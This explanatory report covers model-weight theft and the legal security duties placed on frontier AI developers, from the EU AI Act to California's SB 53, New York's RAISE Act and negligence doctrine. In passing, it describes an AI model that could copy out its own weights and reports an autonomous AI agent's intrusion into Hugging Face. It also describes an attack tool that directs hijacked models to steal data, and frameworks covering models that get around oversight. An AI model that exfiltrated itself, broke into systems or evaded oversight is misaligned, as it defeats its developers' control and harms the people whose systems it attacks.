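# Cybersecurity and model-weight protection duties for developers of frontier AI models

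## Model weights, how they can be stolen, and when laws began to protect them

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns during training. A large language model has billions or trillions of them, and they determine how the model turns a prompt into an answer. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware to load them can run and alter the model. Since 2023, governments in the United States and the European Union have drawn up rules for developers of the most powerful models, and several of those rules concern how well a developer protects its weights against theft, leakage and tampering. Most of them apply once a model's training passes a set amount of computation.

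Many of these developers keep their weights on servers they control. Customers use the model through a website or an API (an interface that lets one program send requests to another) and never receive the weights. NTIA, the US agency for telecommunications and information policy, contrasts this arrangement with open-weight release, in which the developer lets anyone download the weights. Exfiltration is security specialists' term for an unauthorised transfer of weights out of the systems where the developer keeps them. An outside hacker or an employee with a login can exfiltrate weights. A model that operates computers could in principle copy out its own.

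### What a thief gets

Someone who steals a model's weights has stolen the product itself, which is not true of someone who steals a company's customer records. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research institute RAND, focuses on weights because they combine everything expensive about a model: the data, computing power and improvements in method that went into training it. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A competitor reproducing either model legitimately would have to spend on that scale again. A thief needs only the model's architecture, meaning the structure the weights fit into, and the computing power to run the model, which RAND put in 2024 at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). The thief may be able to work out the architecture from the weights.

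Copying model weights leaves the original files in place and the service running, so the owner may never learn of the theft unless they notice the copying itself.

Developers train their models to refuse certain requests, such as help with building weapons, and watch customers' accounts for misuse, but neither safeguard works once the weights are stolen. NTIA explains that a hostile user can remove the trained refusals by fine-tuning the model (training it a little further on new examples), which takes much less skill and computing power than training a model from scratch. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, calls the safeguards on downloadable models "effectively meaningless" in CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. He was talking about models that developers publish on purpose, but the same holds for a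 stolen one. NTIA points out that people also get forbidden answers from closed services with clever prompts, and sometimes fine-tune the models through the API, but the operator of a closed service can see this happening and ban the account.

The loss is also permanent, because a developer cannot recall stolen weights the way a company can reset stolen passwords. Taking the file off one website does not remove the copies that people have already downloaded. NTIA gives the example of the French company Mistral AI, which deliberately released its Mixtral 8x7B model over BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol that no single party controls. A thief could use the same channel. Very large models are somewhat easier to contain because they usually have to run in a commercial data centre, whose owner can receive a takedown request, but this is little help against a foreign state with its own data centres.

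A model's size also affects how long it takes to steal. A model with one trillion parameters (roughly, the weights), stored at one byte each, takes up 1 terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. At 1 gigabit per second, an ordinary speed for an office connection, the transfer takes 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours. If the developer caps outgoing traffic from the servers that hold the weights at 10 megabits per second, the transfer takes 800,000 seconds, or a little over 9 days, which gives the security team more time to notice a steady flow of data to an unauthorized destination.

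This is why RAND treats the size of frontier models as an advantage for the defender. RAND adds that most people who use the weights at work don't need to read the whole file, so a company can put the weights behind interfaces that resist copying. But the size advantage has limits. A thief who can process the file before sending it might halve the transfer time by storing each number less precisely, in half a byte instead of one, with some loss of quality. Someone who walks out with a drive doesn't need the network. Smaller models also transfer quickly. A model with 65 billion parameters at two bytes each takes up 130 gigabytes, which can be sent in about 17 minutes at 1 gigabit per second.

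### Distillation, hijacked access and stolen know-how

People often use "stealing a model" to describe distillation, which doesn't involve taking the weights. In distillation, a company sends many questions to someone else's model and trains its own model on the answers. The technique is standard in AI research, and developers use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. It becomes contentious when a competitor does it against the terms of service. In September 2026 three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, of doing so on an industrial scale. According to the agencies' *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the six had drawn billions of tokens from American models over millions of requests since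 at least late 2024, partly through proxy services that hid where the requests came from.

Distillation produces an imitation, and the imitator still has to pay for training. It is hard to say how good the imitation is. Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls* cautions that nobody knows how much of the ability of Kimi, Moonshot's model, comes from distillation and how much from its developers' ingenuity. The owner can also act against distillation while it is happening. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists the agencies' suggestions, which include stricter identity checks, watching for accounts that run day and night, and quietly switching suspects to a weaker model. These measures all depend on the model running on the owner's servers. Even a developer that guarded its weights perfectly could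 lose a good deal to distillation.

An attacker who hijacks access to a model without stealing its weights can no longer run it once the owner closes the opening or cancels the key. Paying customers who misuse a model can be cut off in the same way. In the summer of 2026 the security firm Symantec set up a decoy that looked like an unprotected AI server and caught an attack tool that searches the internet for such servers. Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (2026) reports that the tool instructed any model it reached to find new targets, steal databases and install cryptocurrency miners, for up to 100,000 steps without asking a human. The decoy logged more than 127,000 outside requests, most of them probes for open models and attempts to use stolen keys. The owner of a hijacked model pays the computing bill and may find the model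 implicated in a crime.

Know-how is the hardest of these assets to guard. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) extended RAND's earlier study of weights to "algorithmic insights", the techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better or cheaper. They observe that stolen weights are useful immediately, whereas a stolen insight is useful only to someone with the chips, data and engineers to apply it. To a thief who has those, the insight may be worth more than the weights because it also improves every later model. Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Someone who stole it before its publication could have used it to improve any language model they later trained.

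Such an idea can be very small, which makes it hard to protect. Even RAND's second-lowest level of protection for weights confines them to servers and forbids copies on laptops, which prevents a whole class of attacks. No company can apply that rule to a technique that dozens of engineers have to discuss, write into code and remember. Participants in the RAND workshop thought that even the attention mechanism behind modern language models, one of the most consequential ideas in the field, could have leaked through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

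Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways to get at insights. Most carry over from the study of weights, but six are new, including looking over someone's shoulder, drawing an employee out in conversation, and hiring former employees or getting information out of them. A glimpse of a screen can be enough to steal an insight, but it is at most one step in stealing weights. OpenAI trains its staff with this risk in mind, telling them to wipe whiteboards, leave clothes with the company logo at the office, and be wary of the friendly parent at the playground who keeps asking about work, according to Mint's *AI companies play cat-and-mouse with secret-stealing spies*.

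The central remedy Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose is compartmentalisation, which means splitting knowledge up so that few people hold all of it. They set out five levels of protection, each matched to a more capable class of attacker. The first two are sound company practice. The third adds formal classification of documents and a programme to detect disloyal insiders, and employees begin to feel the restrictions. The fourth and fifth would require shielded and isolated facilities and limits on researchers' travel, and the fifth might also require living quarters on site. These levels are based largely on the judgement of 20 experts, whom RAND consulted at a workshop in May 2025 and afterwards, rather than on evidence of what has stopped real thieves. The experts from the intelligence world mostly considered the advanced physical measures essential against states, while some from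 conventional cybersecurity doubted that they were worth the money.

### The public record

Few losses of model weights are known. In 2024 RAND counted one case, "and arguably two", in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly. The clear case is LLaMA, a language model that Meta offered in February 2023 to researchers who applied for access. By early March copies were circulating on file-sharing networks. The arguable case dates from January 2024, when an impressive model of unknown origin appeared online. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that it was his company's and blamed an over-enthusiastic employee of a customer with early access. The leaked model was a compressed copy of an older one, so it is the weaker example. In both cases the weights leaked through people whom the developer had allowed to have them, and nobody appears to have broken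 into the developer's systems.

The better-documented cases since then mostly concern other things than weights:

- In January 2026 a US jury convicted a former Google engineer of stealing thousands of pages of the company's AI trade secrets and, as Mint recounts, passing them to China.
- In March 2026 Anthropic exposed nearly 3,000 internal documents without any attacker being involved, because a default setting in its content management system made uploaded files public. Drafts about an unreleased model were among them, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026).
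- In July 2026 OpenAI's own models broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. DW, the German broadcaster, quotes the platform's description of an intrusion "driven, end to end, by an autonomous AI agent system". This was not a model carrying off its own weights, but such an escape would call on many of the same skills.
- On 30 September 2026 OpenAI found a recording device behind a television in an executive conference room, and the FBI later arrested one of its engineers. The company told reporters that it had no indication that he had taken weights, source code or customer data, as The Korea Times' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reports. His lawyer, quoted by Mint, stressed that prosecutors had charged him under a recording statute and not with stealing trade secrets.

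The short list may omit thefts that were never disclosed, so it does not prove that weights are safe. LLaMA and the Mistral model are on it because somebody posted them publicly. A government that stole weights to use them would have every reason to keep quiet, and the victim might not know, or might not tell. OpenAI, for example, kept a breach private. A hacker got into an internal forum where employees discussed the company's technology, and managers told staff about it at a meeting in April 2023, according to Mezha.Media's *Хакер викрав секрети OpenAI, але компанія вирішила не розповідати про інцидент публічно* (2024). The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and runs its models. But the public heard nothing for more than a year, and OpenAI did not inform the FBI either, as SweClockers' *Open AI hackat* reports, citing the New York Times. The company reasoned that no customer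 data had been lost.

The record is good evidence about some of the routes, including trusted recipients, insiders and careless configuration. A defence aimed only at foreign hackers would have stopped neither of the two known leaks. But the record is almost useless for estimating how often weights are stolen. The case for legal duties therefore rests mostly on how bad a theft would be and how feasible experts think it is, and only a little on past losses.

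### Why laws count computation

A law meant to protect the most dangerous models needs a way to identify them, preferably before anyone has had a chance to steal them. Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model (often abbreviated as FLOP), is easier to work with than tests of what a model can do, which come late and give results that depend on who runs them and how. Developers plan and pay for compute in advance, so they know roughly how much a model will use before training starts. More compute has generally meant a more capable model, and a high threshold exempts universities and small companies because they cannot afford to reach it.

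Compute is an imperfect proxy for a model's abilities, however, because the amount needed for a given ability falls over time. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite research on language models from 2012 to 2023 in which the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months. If that pace holds, an ability that takes 10^26 operations today will take an eighth of that, about 1.25 × 10^25, in two years, and a threshold fixed at 10^26 will no longer cover it. Public reports suggest that DeepSeek's models rivalled leading American ones on several benchmarks with about a tenth of the compute, partly because of better methods and distillation. But the largest training runs have been growing about fivefold a year, which keeps the leading developers above the threshold. A fixed threshold is therefore a decent way to identify the developers at the frontier in a given year,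 but it works poorly for tracking every model that has a particular dangerous ability.

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 was the first measure in the table. It required developers to report to the government who held their weights and how the weights were protected, but it did not prescribe the protections. The EU AI Act made security itself an obligation.

| Measure | Compute threshold (operations) | Status in December 2026 |
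|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (October 2023) | More than 10^26; more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data | No longer in force: President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025 |
| EU AI Act (2024) | More than 10^25, which creates a presumption of "systemic risk" | In force; duties for general-purpose models apply since 2 August 2025 |
| California SB 1047 (2024) | More than 10^26, at a training cost above $100 million | Never became law: Governor Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024 |
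| California SB 53 (2025) | More than 10^26 | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act (signed December 2025) | More than 10^26 | Enacted; takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | More than 10^26 | Unconfirmed; check the state legislature's record before relying on it |

Because of the tenfold gap between the European and American thresholds, some models exceed only the European one. A common rule of thumb estimates training compute at six operations per parameter for each token of training text. By that rule, training the one-terabyte model from the transfer example on 15 trillion tokens would take about 9 × 10^25 operations. (The rule assumes that the model uses all its parameters for every token, which many recent models do not.) The developer would come under the EU's presumption but remain just below the American thresholds. Training on 20 trillion tokens would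 take 1.2 × 10^26 operations, which would exceed the American thresholds too.

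## How laws word a security duty, from reasonable care to prescribed controls

A few words in each measure determine what a developer above one of these thresholds must do to protect its weights. Since 2023 lawmakers have tried four kinds of wording: a duty to report on security, a duty of "reasonable" protection, a duty of "adequate" protection, and a set of specific controls. In practice, they differ in who decides how much security is enough and whether the developer can find that out before something goes wrong.

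### A duty to report

Executive Order 14110 required the least of developers. President Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), covered "dual-use foundation models", meaning large general models that could seriously endanger security or public health, for example by helping non-experts make biological weapons. A model counted even if its developer had trained it to refuse such requests, which makes sense for theft because a thief can remove the refusals.

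Companies developing these models had to keep the government informed about "the ownership and possession of the model weights" and "the physical and cybersecurity measures taken to protect those model weights". They also had to describe how they protected the training process against sophisticated threats, a requirement that concerns tampering more than theft.

The order set no minimum standard, so a company that kept its weights on an unlocked laptop and truthfully reported this would have complied. But the duty also applied to companies that only intended to build such a model, so officials could have learned of weak security before there was anything to steal. They would also have learned what developers actually do, which anyone writing a stricter rule would need to know. The duty ended when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. In *New U.S. AI Executive Order Favors Tech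 Innovation While Prioritizing Security*, the law firm Linklaters interprets the revocation as a sign of a lighter approach to AI regulation in general.

### Reasonable protections

SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), would have required developers to put in place "reasonable administrative, technical, and physical cybersecurity protections" before starting to train a covered model. These would have had to guard against unauthorised access, misuse and unsafe modification, and to suit the model's risks, "including from advanced persistent threats or other sophisticated actors". An advanced persistent threat is a skilled, well-funded attacker who combines hacking, physical intrusion and deception, usually to get inside an organisation's systems and stay there. In practice, the phrase mostly refers to state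 intelligence services and groups that work for them.

This combination is awkward because "reasonable" suggests ordinary diligence, and few companies anywhere can keep out a determined state. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *A Major Flaw in SP1047 re APTs and Sophisticated Threat Actors*, called the reference to these attackers the single biggest flaw in the bill. However, the post quotes a version of the clause without the word "reasonable", which was in the bill that the legislature sent to the governor. That word meant a developer had to plan for state attackers but did not have to guarantee defeating them. The bill left the courts to decide how far short of that guarantee a developer could fall.

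It gave the courts some help. Developers had to consider industry best practices and guidance from bodies such as NIST, the US standards agency, though they did not have to follow it. The California Legislature also listed four factors for judging whether a developer had taken "reasonable care":

- the quality of its written safety and security protocol
- how faithfully it followed that protocol
- how the protocol compared with those of developers of comparably powerful models
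- how rigorously it investigated and managed the risks of critical harm

None of these factors was conclusive. The list applied to reasonable care, while the security clause required reasonable protections, but a court would probably have used the same factors for both.

The bill had wide support in the legislature, passing its final Senate vote 30 to 9, according to the bill-tracking service FastDemocracy. In his veto message, Governor Newsom faulted the bill because it did not account for whether a system "is deployed in high-risk environments" (quoted in IAPP's *Last-minute legislative decisions shape California's AI, privacy regimes*). His objection was to the bill's scope, so it is not evidence that the security clause was unworkable.

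New York's legislature passed a similar clause on 12 June 2025, according to the bill history in PolicyRisk's *New York S 6953*. The original version of the RAISE Act, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), required a large developer to write and implement a protocol. The protocol had to describe reasonable cybersecurity protections that would "appropriately reduce the risk" of unauthorised access or misuse leading to critical harm, "including by sophisticated actors".

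The New York duty started later than California's would have. It applied before a developer deployed a model, whereas SB 1047's applied before training began. A New York developer that had finished training and was still testing would have held weights well worth stealing without yet owing them any protection under the act. (Using the model inside the company for anything beyond development and evaluation did count as deployment.)

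The New York clause was also narrower, because critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, caused through certain weapons or through an AI acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a serious crime. A competitor's theft of the weights to sell a cheaper chatbot would not have met that definition.

Even if a thief caused a disaster, the developer had a possible defence. Harm by an "intervening human actor" counted against the developer only if its own activities were a substantial factor, that person's conduct was foreseeable as a probable consequence, and better design, security or safety protocols could reasonably have prevented the harm. A developer's lawyers could have argued that theft by a foreign state, followed by an attack, was possible but not probable. New York later replaced the clause with a duty for developers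 to publish and follow their own security practices, as in California's SB 53.

### Adequate protection

The EU's wording is the shortest of the four and the only one in force. Article 55(1)(d) of the AI Act, reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55*, requires the provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk to "ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. The clause contains nothing about weights, theft or any type of attacker.

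Those details are in a recital, one of the numbered explanations that open an EU law. Recitals impose no duties, but courts use them to interpret the articles. The AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 115* lists the dangers that a provider should consider: accidental leaks, unauthorised releases, people getting round safety measures, cyberattacks, unauthorised access and theft. A provider that planned only for outside hackers would therefore miss part of the duty, which also covers leaks like those of LLaMA and Mistral's model. The recital also suggests securing algorithms, servers and data sets as well as weights, and extends protection over the model's whole life "if appropriate".

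"Adequate" may be a stricter word than "reasonable". A judge deciding whether a company acted reasonably normally considers what the precaution would have cost, but can decide whether protection is adequate by comparing it with the risk alone. The recital calls for measures that suit the circumstances and the risks, and doesn't mention cost. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, expressly lists the cost of implementation among the factors a company takes into account when choosing security measures. An AI developer could still argue that cost is one of the "circumstances", or appeal to the general EU principle of proportionality, but it would have less textual support than under the GDPR.

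A GDPR case suggests how a court might handle a theft of weights. In 2019 hackers took data on millions of people from Bulgaria's tax agency. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that the breach alone did not prove the agency's security was inappropriate, but that the agency had to prove its security was appropriate. If the court read Article 55 of the AI Act the same way, a developer whose weights were stolen would not automatically have broken the law, but it would need good records of how it had protected them.

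Article 55 gives developers several ways to show compliance, so they don't have to wait for a court case to make the statute's vague wording specific. They can rely on an approved code of practice, and the EU Code now sets out detailed measures. The annotated text *Article 55* reproduces a second route, under which a developer that follows a harmonised European standard is presumed to comply, as far as the standard covers the duty. A developer that uses neither must show the European Commission some other adequate means of compliance.

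### Prescribed controls

The US Commerce Department took the opposite approach in January 2025 with the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. This export control restricted where companies could send advanced AI chips and the unpublished weights of the most capable models. A company that wanted a general authorisation to equip data centres abroad with American chips had to accept security conditions. The main cybersecurity condition was the High baseline of FedRAMP, the programme through which the US government approves cloud services for its own use.

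The FedRAMP High baseline consists of about 400 controls from a NIST catalogue, many of which set numerical requirements. When Commerce issued the rule, for example, cloud providers under FedRAMP had to scan for vulnerabilities every month, fix high-risk ones within 30 days and commission a penetration test (a simulated attack) every year. A company can establish whether it ran a monthly scan far more easily than whether its security was reasonable.

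But the government designed FedRAMP High for sensitive unclassified data. A data centre could meet every control and still lose its weights to a determined intelligence service. The conditions also applied only to companies that sought the authorisation, which a developer didn't need if it kept its chips and weights in the United States. Nobody learned how well the approach worked, because Commerce announced on 13 May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, two days before companies had to comply with most of it.

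### How courts decide what is reasonable

American law has long used the word "reasonable", and courts have several ways to decide what it requires. The best known comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor while its attendant was ashore. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that an owner is at fault for skipping a precaution if the burden of taking it (B) is less than the probability of the accident (P) multiplied by the loss it would cause (L). Most security measures only reduce P, so B is compared with that reduction multiplied by L.

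The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, applies similar reasoning to data security. Its main statute contains no security standard but bans unfair practices. The statute treats a practice as unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and its benefits do not outweigh that injury. Since the early 2000s, the agency has used this ban and a ban on deceptive practices against dozens of companies with careless security, most of which settled.

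Hackers broke into the hotel company Wyndham's systems three times in 2008 and 2009. When the FTC sued, Wyndham argued that nobody had told it what security the law required. In *FTC v. Wyndham* (2015), a federal appeals court ruled that the statute gave the company fair notice that a court could weigh the likely harm to consumers against the cost of stronger security. The judges thought this should have been especially clear after the second break-in.

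Courts also look at what other companies do, though custom is not a complete defence. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their barges in a storm that a working radio would have warned them about. Most tug owners did not supply radios at the time, but Hand's court still held these owners liable, because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a useful device. SB 1047 would have treated comparison with other developers the same way, as relevant but not conclusive. But only a handful of companies develop frontier models, and they keep most details of their security secret, so a court would have little custom to examine.

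Published standards are easier to use than a general duty of reasonable care. In 2016 California's attorney general listed 20 security controls from the non-profit Center for Internet Security and said that a company lacked reasonable security if it had not implemented every one that applied to it. This was an official's interpretation, not a statute, but it gave companies a list to check themselves against. The nearest equivalent for model weights is the set of security levels proposed in RAND's 2024 research report.

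### Whose losses count

The result of the cost-benefit test depends heavily on what it counts, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a developer can spend $300 million a year on a security programme that cuts the yearly chance of theft from 5% to 2%. If a theft would cost the company $5 billion in lost business, the programme saves it an average of 0.03 × $5 billion, or $150 million a year. That is half the programme's cost, so turning it down is reasonable if only the company's losses count.

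If the theft would also do $50 billion of harm to other people, for example through cyberattacks with the stolen model, the programme's benefit rises to 0.03 × $55 billion, or $1.65 billion. That is more than five times its cost, so turning it down is unreasonable. The programme breaks even when the total loss from the theft is $10 billion.

The gap widens for the most expensive measures. Suppose the first $60 million of the programme reduces the risk from 5% to 3%, and the other $240 million reduces it from 3% to 2%. The first part saves the company $100 million a year, more than it costs. The second saves the company only $50 million, although it saves everyone combined $550 million. A company that considers only its own interests will buy only the first part, which is a good reason to have a legal duty.

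Negligence law exists to make people consider harm to others, so a court would count at least some of the $50 billion. How much would depend on the statute. Under the original RAISE Act, the developer's lost sales would have been irrelevant because only critical harm mattered. Article 55 of the AI Act concerns systemic risks "at Union level", so it is less clear how to treat harm that a stolen European model causes in, for example, Brazil.

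The fines alone would not have made up the difference. The New York State Senate bill capped them at $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, so a developer that ignored the law and paid the maximum would still have saved most of the $300 million. The main penalty in California's SB 1047 was up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, rising to 30% for repeat violations, or up to $20 million and $60 million for a $200 million training run. But SB 1047 also allowed the attorney general to recover damages, including punitive damages, which could have been far larger.

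A harder problem is that nobody knows the real numbers, including how often thieves take weights. The $50 billion is also an average over very different outcomes, and a 1% chance that a theft leads to a $5 trillion catastrophe would produce the same figure. If the programme cut the yearly risk by only half a percentage point, its benefit would be $275 million, too little to pass the test even with everyone's losses included. Expert witnesses could defend either estimate. The cost-benefit test is useful for showing that a company has ignored harm to others, but it can't determine how much a particular developer should spend.

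### An order too vague to enforce

A court or regulator that finds a company's security unreasonable then has to tell the company what to change. The FTC had trouble doing this with LabMD, a small medical laboratory in Atlanta. An employee had installed file-sharing software on a work computer, which exposed a file with personal details of about 9,300 people. In 2016 the FTC ordered LabMD to set up a security programme "reasonably designed" to protect such information.

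In *LabMD v. FTC* (2018), a federal appeals court threw out the FTC's order. The judges assumed, without deciding, that LabMD's poor security had been an unfair practice, but they objected that the order didn't identify anything specific the company had to do or stop doing. If the FTC later accused LabMD of disobeying, the FTC's expert would call some measure necessary and LabMD's expert would disagree. The judge would find nothing in the order to settle the question, and so could not fairly punish the company for contempt.

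The ruling left the duty of reasonable security in place and concerns only the orders that enforce it. It doesn't bind state courts that apply state law, but the original RAISE Act and SB 1047 both let the attorney general seek injunctions, and a state judge might well have had the same concern about those. The FTC responded by writing more specific orders, which name measures such as access controls, encryption and staff training. These orders spell out the general duty for one company at a time, after the event.

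New York's financial regulator prescribes many specific security measures. Its cybersecurity rule for banks, insurers and other licensed companies, in force since 2017, requires a chief information security officer, yearly penetration tests, multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password), notice of serious incidents within 72 hours and an annual statement of compliance.

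In 2021 the regulator fined the brokerage National Securities Corporation $3 million after several breaches. One violation was that the company had not fully introduced multi-factor authentication, which the regulator could establish without deciding what a reasonable brokerage would do. The rule is still somewhat flexible, because companies tailor many measures to their own risk assessments and the security officer can approve an equivalent control in some cases.

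### The argument for open wording

Those who favor words like "reasonable" and "adequate" usually argue that the law should set the aim and let developers choose how to meet it. They reason that attackers keep changing their methods, lists of controls go out of date, and developers know their own systems better than legislators do.

Attackers do change. A list written in 2023 with human hackers in mind might have overlooked the possibility of an AI agent attacking on its own, as OpenAI's models did at Hugging Face in July 2026. The California Legislature anticipated something like it in 2024, when it counted the "escape" of weights as a safety incident alongside theft. But some defences stay useful longer than others. Restricting who can log in and limiting how fast data can leave a server are old ideas that work against both humans and machines. The changing threat is a reason to leave part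 of the duty open, but the law can still require basic controls like these.

Lists of controls do go out of date. In 2017, New York's financial rule required multi-factor authentication mainly for people who reached a company's internal network from outside. The regulator extended the requirement to nearly all access in 2023, but the deadline was November 2025, eight years after the original rule, which is a long time in AI. Still, the regulator didn't need a new statute to make the change. SB 1047 would have had a state agency revise its compute thresholds every year, and the legislature could have arranged the same for a list of controls.

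Developers know their own systems best, including which engineers need access to the weights and which restrictions would stop research. They know less about what foreign intelligence services can do, and governments classify much of that information. A developer also has a reason to use its knowledge to protect its own $5 billion and not the other $50 billion. Developers' knowledge of their systems therefore supports letting them choose how to meet a standard much more than it supports letting them choose the standard.

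Critics of open wording object that it gives companies no notice of what the law requires. *Wyndham* shows that American courts may accept general notice, at least for ordinary hacking that guidance and earlier cases have covered. A frontier developer has less guidance. Decades of advice cover protecting customer records, but there is no case about protecting model weights from attack by a state, and competitors' practices are mostly secret.

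Timing is an even bigger difficulty. Courts usually decide what was reasonable after a loss, when everyone knows how the breach happened and how little it would have cost to prevent. Judges can correct for hindsight, as the Court of Justice did in the Bulgarian case, but they can't make cases arrive sooner. The FTC developed its understanding of reasonable security over many breaches, most of which were bad but survivable. For model weights, there are two known leaks, and no court has ruled on either. Case law would take several more thefts to develop, and nobody can reverse the loss when weights are stolen.

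Open wording therefore works much better when someone has to specify in advance what it requires. Article 55 does this through codes and standards. SB 1047 did it weakly, because it told developers to consider guidance, and very little guidance existed for weights. A general duty combined with a short list of required controls that a regulator can update would keep most of the flexibility and answer most of the complaint that developers can't tell in advance what the law requires. The list would still have to be written by people who understand both AI systems and state attackers, and few public bodies employ many of them.

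### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. Its opening section makes it US policy to protect "American ingenuity and intellectual property from exploitation and theft by adversaries". Model weights are an obvious example of such property, but the order does not require developers to protect them.

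The order's instructions are for federal agencies. It gave them 60 days, until 1 August, to design a voluntary framework under which developers could let the government examine a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The NSA director decides which models qualify, using classified tests of their cyber abilities, so the category doesn't depend on training compute. Access comes with "appropriate" conditions on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property. These conditions appear to protect the developer's model while officials have access to it, rather than set a standard for the developer's own security.

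Another section directs the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. Those people would include a thief who used an AI agent to steal weights from a developer, but the section creates no offence for a developer who made the theft easy. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the order as treating AI as a strategic asset and a new means of attack. Most of the order's concrete instructions deal with attacks.

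The order expressly rules out using its section on frontier models to create mandatory licensing or pre-approval. Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* describes this as part of the administration's preference for voluntary cooperation over mandates. The order imposes no duties on developers that stay out of the framework, though those that join might agree to binding security terms. The law firm WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026) told clients to expect the terms discussed in the following months to include the handling of trade secrets and model weights.

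## The duty to publish one's own security practices and keep to them

California, New York and Illinois let each developer choose its own security measures and then require it to follow them. California did this first with SB 53, which AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) reproduces in full. New York followed most of SB 53 when it amended its own act, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. Governor Hochul signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois has also enacted SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

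The main duty in all three acts falls on "large frontier developers", companies above the 10^26 threshold with yearly revenue over $500 million. These companies must write a frontier AI framework, publish it on their websites, put it into practice and comply with it. The framework sets out how the company manages catastrophic risk, roughly the risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The framework must cover ten topics, including the company's cybersecurity practices for protecting "unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". All three states use the same wording for this topic.

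| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act (amended) | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the framework must describe | How the developer "approaches" each topic | "In detail", how the developer "handles" each topic | How the developer "approaches" each topic |
| Start of the framework duty | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |

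The Illinois act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but its framework duty begins a year later. The section that creates the duty opens with "Beginning January 1, 2028", and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) also gives 2028.

Illinois may still be able to penalise developers during 2027 for breaking their own frameworks. The act sets no separate start date for the penalty for failing to comply with "its own frontier AI framework", and it defines a framework as any documented protocols for managing catastrophic risk. A developer that has published a framework for California already has such a document. The attorney general could argue that breaking it violates Illinois law from the first day of 2027, though a court might hold that the legislature postponed all the framework duties by a year.

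### What the weight clause covers

"Transfer" covers theft and leaks, and "modification" covers tampering, such as training a hidden behaviour into the model. Neither word clearly covers an intruder who runs the model on the developer's own servers without moving the weights. The drafters knew the difference, because they require developers to report unauthorised *access* to weights, as well as modification and exfiltration, if any of these causes death or injury.

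"Internal or external parties" includes employees and contractors, which is important given how LLaMA and Mistral's model leaked. It is less clear whether a model that copies out its own weights is a "party". Another of the ten topics probably covers that case, because it requires the framework to address risks from the company's internal use of its models, including the risk of a model getting around oversight.

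None of the acts defines "unreleased". The term most naturally covers weights that the developer has not published for download, even if customers use the model through an API. But it could also mean the weights of an unreleased *model*, which would exclude every model already on sale. A court would probably reject that reading because it would leave some of a company's most valuable weights unprotected.

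The clause also doesn't specify which attackers a developer's framework must address. SB 1047 mentioned advanced persistent threats, but Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, left them out of SB 53 a year later. A developer can therefore decide whether its framework covers foreign intelligence services. The clause doesn't require developers to protect their algorithmic insights.

### No minimum standard

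New York's wording is the most demanding because it requires a company to describe "in detail" how it "handles" weight security. That should mean an account of what the company does, whereas a company can describe how it "approaches" weight security in a sentence about layered defences and limited access. New York's attorney general would therefore have a better case that a vague paragraph doesn't comply.

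But this difference only affects how much the developer has to write. A company that kept its weights behind one shared password, and described the password policy in detail, would have met New York's description requirement. The developer also has to describe how it incorporates national and international standards and industry best practices. No act lists any standards or practices that it must adopt, even though this topic looks the most like a minimum standard.

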